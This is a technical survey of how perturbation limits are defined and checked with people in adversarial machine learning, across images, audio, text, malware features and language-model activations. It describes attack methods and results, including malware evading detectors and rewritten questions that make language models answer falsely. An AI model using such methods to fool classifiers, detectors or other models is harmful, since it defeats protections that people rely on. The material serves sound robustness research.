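Laidlaw and Feizi's ReColor attack applies one rule to the whole picture that turns each colour into a slightly different one. Its size is measured by how far the rule may move a colour. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) uses the original limit of 0.06. Moving every value of a CIFAR-10 image by that much gives an L∞ distance of about 15/255 and an L2 distance of 3.3, nearly twice what the usual L∞ ball allows.

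*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019; expanded by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2023) contributes several more attacks. One rewrites each pixel as hue, saturation and brightness and perturbs those values. Another removes texture by drawing the outlines of objects in black and whitening everything else, and the attacker decides how far to whiten each pixel. Others add snow, fog or striped noise, or alter the numbers stored in a compressed JPEG file.

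All of these follow one recipe. A function A turns the image x and a list of settings z into the altered image, and the attacker uses projected gradient descent to find the most harmful settings:

x′ = A(x, z), with ‖z‖p ≤ ε.

The Lp norm now limits the settings of the transformation and gives little information about pixel differences. The radii also have no common scale. At medium strength on ImageNet, Kaufmann and colleagues limit hue, saturation and brightness to an L∞ size of 0.03 and the snowflakes to an L2 size of 15. A reader can't tell from these numbers which picture looks more altered.

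### Attacks that a model was not trained for

Defenders rarely know which attack they will face. Kang and colleagues therefore trained 48 models on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, each against one kind of attack at one strength, and tested them against other kinds. To score a model against an attack, they added up its accuracy at six strengths, divided by the sum of the best accuracies that adversarial training against that attack achieves, and multiplied by 100. A score of 50 means the model is half as accurate as models trained against that attack. The last column below averages the scores for six attacks: L1, warping, JPEG, fog, snow and striped noise.

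| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Score against L∞ | Average score against the six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L∞, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L∞, 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| L∞, 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L∞, 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, 9.4 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Training within a norm ball clearly helped against attacks outside it, though one of those six attacks is an Lp attack. Increasing the L∞ radius beyond 8/255 undid part of the gain. A developer who tested only with L∞ attacks would choose the model trained at 16/255 over the one trained at 4/255 and get less protection against everything else. Training against L∞ and L2 together reached 50.9, practically the same as training against L2 alone, but took twice as much computation.

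Kaufmann and colleagues replaced these scores with plain accuracy, averaged over eight attacks on the full ImageNet. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 1.6% of the attacked images correctly. Training against L∞ changes of 8/255 raised this to 10.0%, and training against L2 changes of 5 raised it to 13.9%, but both reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 76% to about 55%. The eight-attack averages also overstate the models' robustness, because a real attacker can choose the most effective attack. The L∞ model correctly classified only 0.7% of images overlaid with coloured polygons, so its accuracy is at most 0.7% against an attacker who can choose any of the eight attacks.

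Four paid raters classified each image. Their majority vote was correct for 91.2% of the attacked images and 95.4% of the unaltered ones, so most of the models' errors were real errors.

Some networks did well without adversarial training. ConvNeXt-V2-large, a modern network trained on far more data than the ResNet-50, scored 0% under L∞ attacks of 4/255 but 19.2% under the eight other attacks. DINOv2, trained on a huge collection of unlabelled images, did best of all with 27.7%. That figure may be too high because the eight attacks rely on PGD, which overestimated DINOv2's accuracy under L∞. Ordinary PGD left it with 15.3% accuracy there, but two of the attacks in AutoAttack reduced it to zero.

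One method learns what noise to train on so that a model resists several Lp attacks at once. On CIFAR-10, it reached 51.1% on the corresponding test. The paper's main text compares this with 21.4% for "the best" Lp-trained model, but its table lists an L∞ model at 39.8%, so the gain is about 11 points.

Dai and colleagues assume that no initial training will cover every attack. They train a model against the attacks known at the time, then adjust it briefly whenever a new one appears. On its own, this procedure makes the model less resistant to earlier attacks. For example, adjusting it to warping lowers its resistance to L2 changes. They prove that, apart from a sampling error, the gap between a model's average losses under two attacks is at most a constant times the sum of two averages, one for each attack, of how far the attack can move the logits. They therefore added a penalty on the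 L2 distance between the logits of an image and those of its attacked copy. In one sequence of attacks, this raised accuracy against the worst of L2, warping and recolouring by 5.48 percentage points. Because the penalty measures distance between the model's outputs, it can be applied to a rotation or a tint as easily as to noise.

### The norm ball as a minimum requirement

Supporters of norm balls can reply that nobody meant them to cover snow or rotations. Rando's group calls resistance within a ball necessary but not sufficient. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) describes a setting in which it must be necessary, because it defines an unforeseen attacker as one who may make every change the defender trained for and some others. A model's accuracy against the larger set of changes can never exceed its accuracy against the smaller one, so a model with 0% accuracy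 inside the ball also has 0% accuracy against an attacker who can choose between faint noise and a rotation.

This is a sound reason to test models with norm balls, provided the radius is small enough to preserve the human label, but a weaker reason to expect that training inside a ball will bring wider robustness. The ImageNet results show a small benefit from such training, and the MNIST results show that it can remove robustness a model already had. The argument also depends on an attacker who can add precise noise. If an attacker can only tilt a camera, L∞ accuracy gives neither a lower nor an upper bound on the model's accuracy under that attack.

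Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, makes the broader objection that perturbations inside the ball are a small part of all the changes that preserve an image's class. He would drop the distance from the definition and count any altered image that keeps its true class and fools the model, partly to make the problem harder and push researchers towards different kinds of network. But someone would then have to establish the true class of every altered image, which distances were meant to avoid. A workable compromise is to use a fixed list of transformations and check the limit for each one separately on people. In Kaufmann's study, raters recognised 93.4% of the images with striped noise but only 80.2% of those from an attack that greys the picture and shifts the colours in horizontal bars. They judged 16% of the latter too corrupted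 or ambiguous to label.

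## Distances proposed as replacements

A distance that agreed with human judgement would need only one limit, whatever the attacker did to the image, whereas a list of transformations needs a separate limit for each entry and omits any change that nobody thought to list. Some proposed distances are fixed formulas, as the Lp norms are, and others use neural networks.

### SSIM

SSIM, the structural similarity index that Wang's group published in 2004, compares two images one small window at a time. Suppose the pixel values in a window have mean μ and variance σ² in the first image, mean μ′ and variance σ′² in the second, and covariance s between the two. The score for that window is

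(2μμ′ + C1)(2s + C2) / ((μ² + μ′² + C1)(σ² + σ′² + C2)).

The terms with μ compare brightness. The others compare contrast and structure, because the covariance is high only when the same pixels are bright in both images. C1 and C2 are small constants that keep the score stable in dark or flat windows. SSIM averages this score over all windows, and two identical images score 1.

This formula gives different scores to changes that have the same size under every Lp norm. With the usual constants, brightening a mid-grey window by 8/255 gives a score of 0.998. Randomly adding or subtracting 8/255 at each pixel gives about 0.99 in a strongly textured window (standard deviation 0.2) but 0.48 in a flat one. People also find noise easier to see in flat areas.

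SSIM is differentiable, so an attack can include it in its objective, as Sharif and colleagues did in their attacks. But they found that SSIM can be low for similar pictures and high for different ones. A picture of a horse scored only 0.36 against a rotated and shifted copy of itself, because SSIM still compares pixels at the same position. Two pictures of different animals scored 0.89, while one of them scored only 0.77 against a copy of itself with random noise. Any SSIM limit loose enough to allow the noisy copy would also allow the picture of the other animal.

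Combining several measures does not automatically help. If an image has to satisfy the limit on every measure, the combination rejects every similar image that at least one limit rejects. If it has to satisfy only one limit, the combination accepts every dissimilar image that at least one limit accepts.

### Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance, also called earth mover's distance, measures how much brightness must move between pixels to turn one image into another, multiplied by how far it moves. A small shift should therefore produce a small distance. Wong, Schmidt and Kolter used it to limit an attack in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (2019).

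For the 8 × 8 striped images from the previous section, shifting the stripes by one pixel gives a Wasserstein distance of 32 for every stripe width. Spreading the brightness evenly, which leaves a plain grey square, gives a distance of 16 for stripes one pixel wide, 32 for two and 64 for four. With the widest stripes, the shifted copy is half as far from the original as the grey square is, whereas L2 put both at the same distance. With the narrowest stripes, the grey square is still closer. The Wasserstein distance therefore handles shifts well only when they are small compared with the details in the picture.

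The Wasserstein distance requires both images to have the same total brightness. Rescaling them first solves that problem, but then multiplying every pixel value in an image by the same number gives an image at distance zero from the original. In Sen's tests, just-noticeable changes to a whole picture and to a small part of it had very different distances.

### LPIPS

Zhang, Isola and colleagues took another approach in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018). Their measure, LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), compares two images by how a trained image classifier responds to them:

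1. Run both images through the same network, often AlexNet, and record the activations at several layers.
2. At each position in a layer, rescale the list of activations to length 1.
3. Multiply each activation by a learned weight, take the squared difference between the two images and average over positions.
4. Add up the results for all layers.

The weights come from the BAPPS data set, for which people looked at a small reference image and two distorted copies and chose the copy closer to the reference. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (Ghildyal and Liu, 2023) reports scores for agreement with these choices: 63.2% for L2, 63.1% for SSIM and 69.8% for LPIPS. People often disagreed, which keeps all the scores low. In the 12,227 cases where everyone chose the same copy, L2 agreed with them 79.7% of the time and LPIPS 92.4%.

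In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) attacked models that answer questions about images, using perturbations with an L∞ limit of 8/255. They compared these perturbations with two harmless operations.

| Change | Mean LPIPS | Mean SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation of up to 8/255 | 0.067 | 0.892 |
| Cropping by two pixels and resizing | 0.074 | 0.696 |
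| Saving as a high-quality JPEG | 0.006 | 0.967 |

The attack and the crop changed the images by about the same amount as measured by LPIPS, but the crop changed them much more as measured by SSIM. The LPIPS distances of individual attacked images ranged up to 0.385, although all had the same L∞ limit. Khanmohammadi and colleagues call the perturbation small but do not claim it is invisible, since they could see it in a minority of images on close inspection.

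### Perceptual adversarial training

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, replaced the norm ball with a limit on LPIPS. Ideally, they wanted to train a model against every change that people cannot notice. No program can compute that set, so they allowed the attacker any image x′ for which

‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖2 ≤ ε,

where φ(x) is the list of all the rescaled activations for image x. This is an L2 ball again, but in the network's activations instead of the pixels. They left out the learned weights, so the method needs no human judgements, and they took a square root. Their radii are therefore on a different scale from the LPIPS values in the table above.

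Projected gradient descent needs to know the best small step within the limit. For a small step δ, the activations change by about Jδ, where J is the Jacobian of φ. If g is the gradient of the loss, the attack must maximise g · δ while keeping ‖Jδ‖2 below the step size, and the best δ is proportional to

(JᵀJ)⁻¹g.

Suppose two pixels have equal gradients and affect separate activations, but the activations respond ten times as strongly to the first pixel. The best step then changes the second pixel 100 times as much as the first, so the attack puts most of the change where the network that measures distance is least sensitive. J is too large to invert, so Laidlaw and colleagues approximated this step in a method they called Perceptual PGD.

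Their stronger attack, the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA), adapts Carlini and Wagner's approach. It maximises the gap between the highest wrong logit and the correct one, minus a penalty when the LPIPS distance exceeds ε, equal to λ times the excess. The attack tries values of λ from 0.01 to 100, raising λ whenever the result lies outside the ε-ball.

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) uses the min-max formula from Mądry's group but replaces the L∞ ball with the LPIPS ball. To save time, it uses a version of LPA that doesn't search for λ or pull an image back if it ends up outside the ball.

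Laidlaw and colleagues collected about 14,000 judgements of 2,800 image pairs on Mechanical Turk to compare radii across attacks. Participants saw one image for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second and the other image for a second, then said whether the two images were the same. They called 4.1% of identical pairs different. The table shows how often they called an original and its altered copy different at three strengths of each attack.

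| Attack | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ (2/255, 4/255, 8/255) | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| L2 (2.4, 4.7, 9.4) | 8% | 12% | 51% |
| JPEG | 6% | 16% | 51% |
| Warping | 8% | 17% | 37% |
| Recolouring | 14% | 42% | 75% |
| Perceptual PGD (0.25, 0.5, 1) | 7% | 9% | 25% |
| LPA (0.25, 0.5, 1) | 14% | 27% | 45% |

Across these settings, average LPIPS distance correlated at 0.94 with how often people noticed the change. But a correlation between averages can hide large errors on single images, and changes at the same LPIPS radius were more visible for some attacks than others. At a radius of 0.5, people noticed 9% of the changes made by Perceptual PGD and 27% of those made by LPA. The paper calls LPA's images at this radius imperceptible, which is too strong.

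The researchers then trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes and tested them at the medium strengths. The "All five" column counts an image only if the network classified it correctly under all five attacks listed to the left.

| Training | Unaltered | L∞ | L2 | JPEG | Warping | Recolouring | All five | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 10.8% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
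| L2 | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 56.6% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| PAT, distance from AlexNet | 75.7% | 46.8% | 41.0% | 55.9% | 39.0% | 40.8% | 25.5% | 1.6% |
| PAT, distance from the network in training | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 53.0% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% | 2.4% |

PAT used none of the five attacks in training. Its AlexNet version matched L2 training on unaltered images and on the first three attacks, and did much better against warping and recolouring. This is good evidence that a limit on LPIPS covers a wider range of changes than a norm ball, without further reducing accuracy on unaltered images.

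On CIFAR-10, the advantage was less clear. A network trained with PAT using its own activations classified 21.9% of images correctly under all four attacks tested, compared with 21.4% for a network trained directly on the worst of those four, though PAT took a quarter of the time. The result also depended on training images that lay outside the stated radius of 0.5. When the researchers moved these images back within the radius, accuracy fell from 21.9% to 5.8%. The choice of radius therefore matters as much for LPIPS as for an Lp norm, and the stated radius understates the size of the changes that the network learned to resist.

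PAT also failed to make networks robust within the LPIPS ball itself. LPA reduced the best network's accuracy to 2.4% on the ImageNet classes and 9.8% on CIFAR-10.

### Attacking the metric

LPIPS compares images using a neural network's activations, which small perturbations can change a great deal. An attacker may therefore be able to manipulate the distance as well as the classifier.

Ghildyal and Liu tested this on the 12,227 BAPPS cases in which all the human raters chose the same copy. They took the copy that a metric ranked closer to the reference and perturbed it to make the metric rank the other copy closer. Projected gradient descent could change each value by at most about 4/255, and the fast gradient sign method by at most about 6/255. A third attack could change only one pixel, but by any amount. The table gives the share of initially correct rankings that each attack reversed.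 DISTS is another measure based on network activations, designed to tolerate small distortions of shape and texture.

| Measure | Agreement with people before the attack | Fast gradient sign | Projected gradient descent | One pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 79.7% | 39% | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 80.8% | 70% | 54% | 18% |
| LPIPS, AlexNet | 92.4% | 64% | 78% | 82% |
| LPIPS, VGG | 89.8% | 77% | 88% | 66% |
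| DISTS | 91.3% | 27% | 21% | 67% |

Before an attack with projected gradient descent, LPIPS with AlexNet agreed with people much more often than L2 did. After the attack, only 20% of all its rankings were still correct, compared with 61% for L2 and 72% for DISTS. A learned metric such as DISTS can therefore be both more accurate than L2 and harder to attack with projected gradient descent, though DISTS did badly against the one-pixel attack.

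A reversal does not always mean that a metric is flawed. Any perturbation of the closer copy can increase its L2 distance from the reference, and if the two copies were almost equally close, a small increase is enough to reverse their ranking. Ghildyal and Liu also judged by eye that the perturbations were imperceptible, and did not ask participants to rank the attacked copies again.

Attacks succeed less often when the attacker doesn't know which metric a system uses. Ghildyal and Liu selected 2,726 warped images that reversed the ranking by LPIPS with AlexNet. These images reversed only 6% of the correct rankings by DISTS and by LPIPS with VGG. Adding 20 steps of projected gradient descent against AlexNet raised this to 33% for DISTS and 43% for LPIPS with VGG.

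All these attacks make similar images measure as far apart, which would help someone evade a filter that looks for copies of known pictures. This does not help an attacker who has to stay within an LPIPS limit, because that attacker needs an image that people see as different but LPIPS places nearby. The error these attacks exploit still harms training, because it leaves similar-looking images outside the ball.

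In *R-LPIPS*, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) demonstrated the first kind of error with perturbations of up to 0.05, or about 13/255. Nearly every image they tested had an LPIPS distance of more than 0.5 from its original. They call such perturbations nearly imperceptible, but participants in Laidlaw's study noticed 39% of L∞ changes at only 8/255.

R-LPIPS tries to make LPIPS more robust by learning the channel weights through adversarial training. Perturbing one of the two copies by up to 8/255 reduced LPIPS's average score over the six kinds of distortion in BAPPS from 69.8% to 59.9%. R-LPIPS fell from 69.2% to 62.4%, so it was slightly less accurate than LPIPS on unaltered images and only 2.5 points more accurate under attack.

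Ghazanfari and colleagues also ran LPA with R-LPIPS as the limit. At a radius of 0.5, it reduced the accuracy of the two CIFAR-10 networks with perceptual adversarial training from 2.1% and 9.8% to 0.0% and 0.2%. They present this as a stronger attack, but R-LPIPS gives much smaller distances than LPIPS for the same perturbation, so a radius of 0.5 probably allows larger changes. The researchers describe the changes as invisible but report no test with participants.

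### DreamSim and hardened metrics

Newer metrics use networks trained on far more data. CLIP learns to match images with captions and turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding. The angle between two embeddings can be used as a distance. DreamSim combines three such networks and adjusts them to fit human judgements of similarity in the NIGHTS data set, whose images differ in properties such as pose, viewpoint, colour and the number of objects. DreamSim therefore measures whether two images have similar content rather than whether people can tell them apart.

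*Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* (2026) tested how consistently DreamSim, LPIPS and DISTS place two pieces of the same original texture closer to each other than to a computer-generated imitation. DreamSim did so most consistently. The test assumes that people would also judge the two original pieces to be more alike.

Without special training, these metrics are easy to attack. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) reduced one CLIP model's accuracy on NIGHTS from 85.1% to 0.0% by perturbing the reference image by up to 4/255. They then trained a copy of the model to give each perturbed image nearly the same embedding that the original model gives the unaltered one. The copy scored 71.8% under attack. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images,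 but the copy scored 91.1% on them, six points higher than the original model.

The hardened copy did much worse on BAPPS, where its accuracy under attack was 20.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing. BAPPS is more relevant to research on adversarial examples because the images in each comparison are distorted copies of the same original.

Ghazanfari's group went further with LipSim, a metric with certified robustness. Its network never increases L2 distances, so changing an image by δ moves its features by at most ‖δ‖2. If copy A is closer to the reference than copy B by a margin m, perturbing the reference changes each of the two feature distances by at most ‖δ‖2, so A remains closer as long as ‖δ‖2 is below m/2. Croce and colleagues criticise LipSim and R-LPIPS for losing too much accuracy on unaltered images. LipSim's guarantee holds only within an L2 ball, and the hardened CLIP models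 are trained on perturbations in an L∞ ball, so both approaches still require choosing an Lp radius.

Recent attack papers report many measures. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) uses nine because individual measures can disagree and can themselves be attacked. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) uses seven, including SSIM, LPIPS and DISTS, and the same attack scored best on all of them. Such agreement makes it less likely that one flawed measure produced the result, but the measures could still share a flaw.

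### A perfect distance would be a perfect classifier

Under an aligned distance, an image is always closer to images of its own class than to images of any other class. Tramèr and colleagues show in Lemma 4 of their paper that constructing such a distance is as hard as classifying every image correctly.

With an aligned distance for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, one labelled picture from each class would be enough to classify every photograph perfectly. Each new photograph would get the label of the closest labelled picture. A new photograph of a frog, for example, would have to be closer to the labelled frog than to the other nine pictures, because only the labelled frog shares its class.

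Conversely, a perfect classifier gives an aligned distance, which is 0 between two images with the same label and 1 between two images with different labels. This distance is 0 between any two images of cats, so it does not measure whether anyone would notice a change. Predicting what people notice is therefore a separate goal from alignment, which concerns only labels.

The lemma compares the difficulty of two problems and does not prove that either is impossible. It also concerns distances that are right about every image. A fair benchmark needs only a radius within which the label stays the same, which is a much weaker requirement. An approximate distance can also be useful, as the results of perceptual adversarial training show. But an attacker can search for images on which the approximation fails, so a distance used to test a classifier should be more reliable than the classifier on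 those images.

Sharif and colleagues considered setting a separate radius for each image, but without an automatic way to choose the radii, a person would have to examine every image. Until better measures exist, they recommend testing with people as well as reporting distances. Cost limits how often researchers do this, and it is why *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) includes a user study for only one of the several classifiers on which it evaluates attacks. Having people check only the finished images, as Bartoldson's group did on CIFAR-10, is still far cheaper than having them guide an attack's search.

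## Text, sound, software and model internals

Lp distances carry over most easily to sound, because a recording, like an image, is a list of numbers that an attacker can change by small amounts. Words and programs can't be changed this way. The activations inside a language model can, but nobody can tell what an altered activation means by looking at it.

### Sound

Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, attacked DeepSpeech, a neural network that turns speech into text. It receives 16,000 numbers for each second of sound. They kept the L∞ norm from their work on images but measured it relative to the recording, in decibels:

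20 · log10(largest change / largest value in the recording).

The largest change to a recording can be measured in decibels relative to the recording's peak, where −20 dB is a tenth of the peak and −40 dB is a hundredth. Carlini and Wagner took 100 recordings, chose ten false transcriptions for each, and succeeded every time. The average change was −31 dB, or 2.8% of the peak, which they compared to the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking. They conceded that the measure might be imperfect and invited readers to listen to the results. Other researchers use the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares average power and is therefore a relative L2 distance on a logarithmic scale.

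Neither measure accounts for where in the recording a change falls. A loud sound hides quieter ones at nearby frequencies (*frequency masking*), so a hiss that nobody hears during a vowel may become audible in the pause that follows. *TransferBreaker* (2026) limits perturbations to about 1/500 of the speech's energy, but concludes from computed quality scores that people may still hear them faintly between words.

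Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, built masking into their attack. The attack divides the recording into overlapping windows of about an eighth of a second and finds the loud peaks in each window's spectrum. It uses these peaks to estimate, for each frequency, the threshold below which the recording should hide any added sound. It penalises only the part of the perturbation above that threshold. Optimising this penalty from scratch was hard, so the attack first finds a small perturbation under an L∞ limit and then drops the limit. About 80 people recruited online judged the results.

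| Clip | Share who heard noise in it | Share who called it identical to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 19% | 85% |
| Altered, with masking | 23% | 76% |
| Altered, with Carlini and Wagner's attack | 66% | 24% |

The masked clips were only slightly more noticeable than unaltered ones, but listeners could sometimes tell the two apart. When asked which of two clips sounded more natural, they chose the unaltered version over the masked one 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Masking helped much less when the perturbation had to survive simulated room echoes. In that test, 83% of listeners heard noise in the altered clips and 6% heard it in the unaltered ones.

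Vadillo and Santana (2020), in *On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples*, tested the decibel measure. They made perturbations for spoken commands such as "yes" and "stop", each meant to work on any recording of one command. Earlier papers had accepted anything below −32 dB, and for every command about 90% or more of the altered clips met that standard. Eighteen listeners heard an original and its altered copy, then one of the two again, and had to say which it was. They answered correctly 97.2% of the time for quiet recordings, 91.7% for medium ones and 55.6% for loud ones.

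The same perturbation is louder relative to a quiet recording than to a loud one, so some quiet clips may not have met the −32 dB standard. That is less likely for the medium clips, which people also identified easily. Each percentage comes from only 36 trials, and the 95% confidence interval for loud clips runs from 38% to 72%, so the study does not prove that loud speech hides these perturbations completely. Listeners still understood most of the commands, mishearing 4 of 106 altered clips and 9 of 110 unaltered ones.

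Vadillo and Santana recommend measuring the speech and the background separately, and using average as well as peak levels. One clip on their demonstration page, *On the Human Evaluation of Audio Adversarial Examples*, measures −35 dB by the usual method and −8 dB by theirs. The University of the Basque Country (2021) reports in *Seeking a way of preventing audio models for AI machine learning from being fooled* that a later version of the study, with 36 listeners, reached the same conclusion. Vadillo said there that different kinds of sound will probably need different measures.

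Music seems to be harder still. In *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack*, Liu, Sang and colleagues (2025) had 200 volunteers rate 18,000 pairs of original and altered clips. The signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of only 0.18 with the ratings, and the best existing measure reached 0.35. The low figure is partly explained by changes to pitch or speed in some clips. The ratio exaggerates these changes because it compares clips instant by instant, as pixel distances do with a shifted picture. When listeners instead chose the more similar of two altered versions, the best existing measure reached 0.44 and a network the researchers trained for the purpose reached 0.65.

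### Text

A language model receives text as a list of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number from a fixed vocabulary. The numbers are only labels, so tokens 500 and 501 may have nothing in common. For this reason, *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) notes that Lp norms do not apply directly to text. Lp norms can measure distances between *embeddings*, the lists of numbers the model looks up for each token, but someone typing a message can only produce the embeddings of real tokens.

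For text, the usual replacement for an Lp norm is *edit distance*, also called Levenshtein distance, which is the fewest characters you must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. Researchers can prove robustness under it, much as they do for norm balls. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) checks that a classifier gives the same answer for every text within k edits of the original. *AdaptDel* (2025) adapts randomized smoothing by deleting random parts of the text instead of adding noise.

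Edit distance has the same weakness as L0, because it counts changes regardless of their effect. Replacing one letter turns "this offer is now valid" into "this offer is not valid", while replacing "movie" with "film" takes five edits and hardly changes the meaning. A model proven robust to any single edit may therefore have to give the same answer for two sentences with opposite meanings.

Many attacks instead limit the change in meaning, as estimated by a *sentence encoder*. This is a network that turns a sentence into a vector u, and the similarity of two sentences is the cosine of the angle between their vectors,

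u · v / (‖u‖2 ‖v‖2),

which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The attacker must keep the cosine above a threshold. Like an Lp radius, the threshold has a meaning for people only if someone has checked it with people.

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) made that check in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. They observed that two different texts are never indistinguishable, so an attack on text has to preserve something else. They listed four possible requirements: the same meaning, correct grammar, few changed characters, and a text that doesn't look altered. They examined two well-known attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, which replace words with supposed synonyms until a classifier changes its prediction.

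People rated whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70, both well below 4, the rating for agreement. In one film review, TextFooler replaced "riveting" with "baffling" and "romantic ride" with "sappy motorbike". The classifier's output changed from positive to negative, which counted as a successful attack, although a reader might well have changed their judgment too. A grammar checker found more errors in half of TextFooler's altered texts than in the originals.

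Morris and colleagues then used human ratings to set stricter limits. They raised the minimum cosine similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, set the minimum for whole sentences at 0.98, and rejected changes that introduced grammatical errors.

| Reviews | Meaning rating, original limits | Meaning rating, stricter limits | Attack success, original limits | Attack success, stricter limits |
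|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

Most of the original success therefore depended on replacements that were not close synonyms. Dropping only the word-similarity limit raised the success rate back to between 53% and 87%, while dropping only the grammar check barely changed it. A better search might find more examples within the strict limits, but GeneticAttack's much slower search reached only 12.0% on the Rotten Tomatoes reviews.

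Average ratings do not show how many individual texts kept their meaning. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025), human judges found that 7% of the texts produced by a more recent word-replacement attack preserved the original meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. The texts came from a single data set, and nearly all were aimed at an adversarially trained model, which may have forced the attack to make larger changes. Readers also often notice such changes. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), a study of nine attacks with 378 participants, people recognised 60.3% of the altered texts as the work of a computer.

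Loose thresholds remain a problem because an attack searches for texts on which the similarity measure is wrong. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) rewrites questions so that language models answer them falsely. With a minimum cosine similarity of 0.75, the search always found a rewrite that worked, but 93% of these rewrites failed a stricter test that required each version of the question to imply the other. *perturber* (2026) uses a language model to judge the meaning and edit distance to confirm that the wording changed. It found that embedding cosine largely agreed with the judge, so it would have added little as a second check.

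### Software and tables

Columns in a table of data often depend on one another. Suppose a lender records an applicant's income as 40,000, debt as 10,000 and debt-to-income ratio as 0.25. If an attacker changes only the ratio, to 0.24, the new row is 0.01 away from the old one under L1, L2 and L∞. But no applicant could have these figures, so a classifier's error on that row is harmless unless someone can tamper with the table itself.

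Many parts of a program depend on one another. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes *feature space*, which contains the lists of numbers a classifier receives, from *problem space*, which contains the actual programs, documents or images. DREBIN, a detector of Android malware, describes each app by thousands of zeros and ones that record properties such as whether it asks for a certain permission or contains a certain web address. An attacker can easily compute which of these numbers to change, but building a working app with exactly those numbers may be difficult or impossible.

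Pierazzi and colleagues therefore replace the norm limit with four constraints: which changes the attacker can make, what the program must still do, whether it would look plausible to an inspector, and whether the changes would survive routine processing, such as the removal of unused code. Biggio's group had already used a constraint of the first kind when they allowed the attacker only to increase keyword counts in PDF files.

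Changes to real programs also have side effects. If an attacker adds a function from a harmless app, they must also add the code it depends on, which switches on further features. The detector then receives x + δ + η, where δ is the intended change and η the side effects. The attacker usually cannot calculate η in advance, and η may make the app look more or less suspicious.

Pierazzi's team assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the detector and added code from harmless apps to malicious ones without changing the malicious apps' behaviour. Every app that their tools could modify without crashing evaded both DREBIN and Sec-SVM, a hardened version that spreads its weights over more features. Sec-SVM looked more robust when measured by the number of features the attack had to change, but the additional changes took little effort. Most modifications took less than 100 seconds, and the size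 and other statistics of most altered apps stayed within the normal range for harmless ones. Measuring the attacker's effort with an Lp norm had therefore overestimated how well Sec-SVM defended against the attack.

Feature vectors are still useful for ruling attacks out. Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a real program can evade a detector only if some feature vector that satisfies the domain's constraints also evades it. A defender who excluded all such vectors would therefore be safe, but excluding only those in a small norm ball is not enough, because a working program that evades the detector may have a feature vector far outside the ball.

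### Model internals

Adversarial training of language models needs a damaging input for every training example, and searching through combinations of tokens takes a lot of computation. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) gives this as the reason for *latent adversarial training*, which perturbs the activations the model computes from the text. Related methods perturb the embeddings. Both kinds of perturbation can vary continuously, so projected gradient descent works as it does on pixels.

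*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) describes one such procedure for GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. For each small batch of text, the training program does the following:

1. It computes the average L2 length of the token embeddings and sets the radius to a fixed fraction of it.
2. It adds a random perturbation to each embedding and runs ten steps of projected gradient descent to make the model worse at predicting the next token.
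3. It updates the model to reduce (1 − α) times the loss on the original text plus α times the loss on the perturbed embeddings.

If the average length were 4, a fraction of 5% would give a radius of 0.2. The researchers tried fractions of 5%, 7.5% and 10%, with α set to 0.2 or 0.5.

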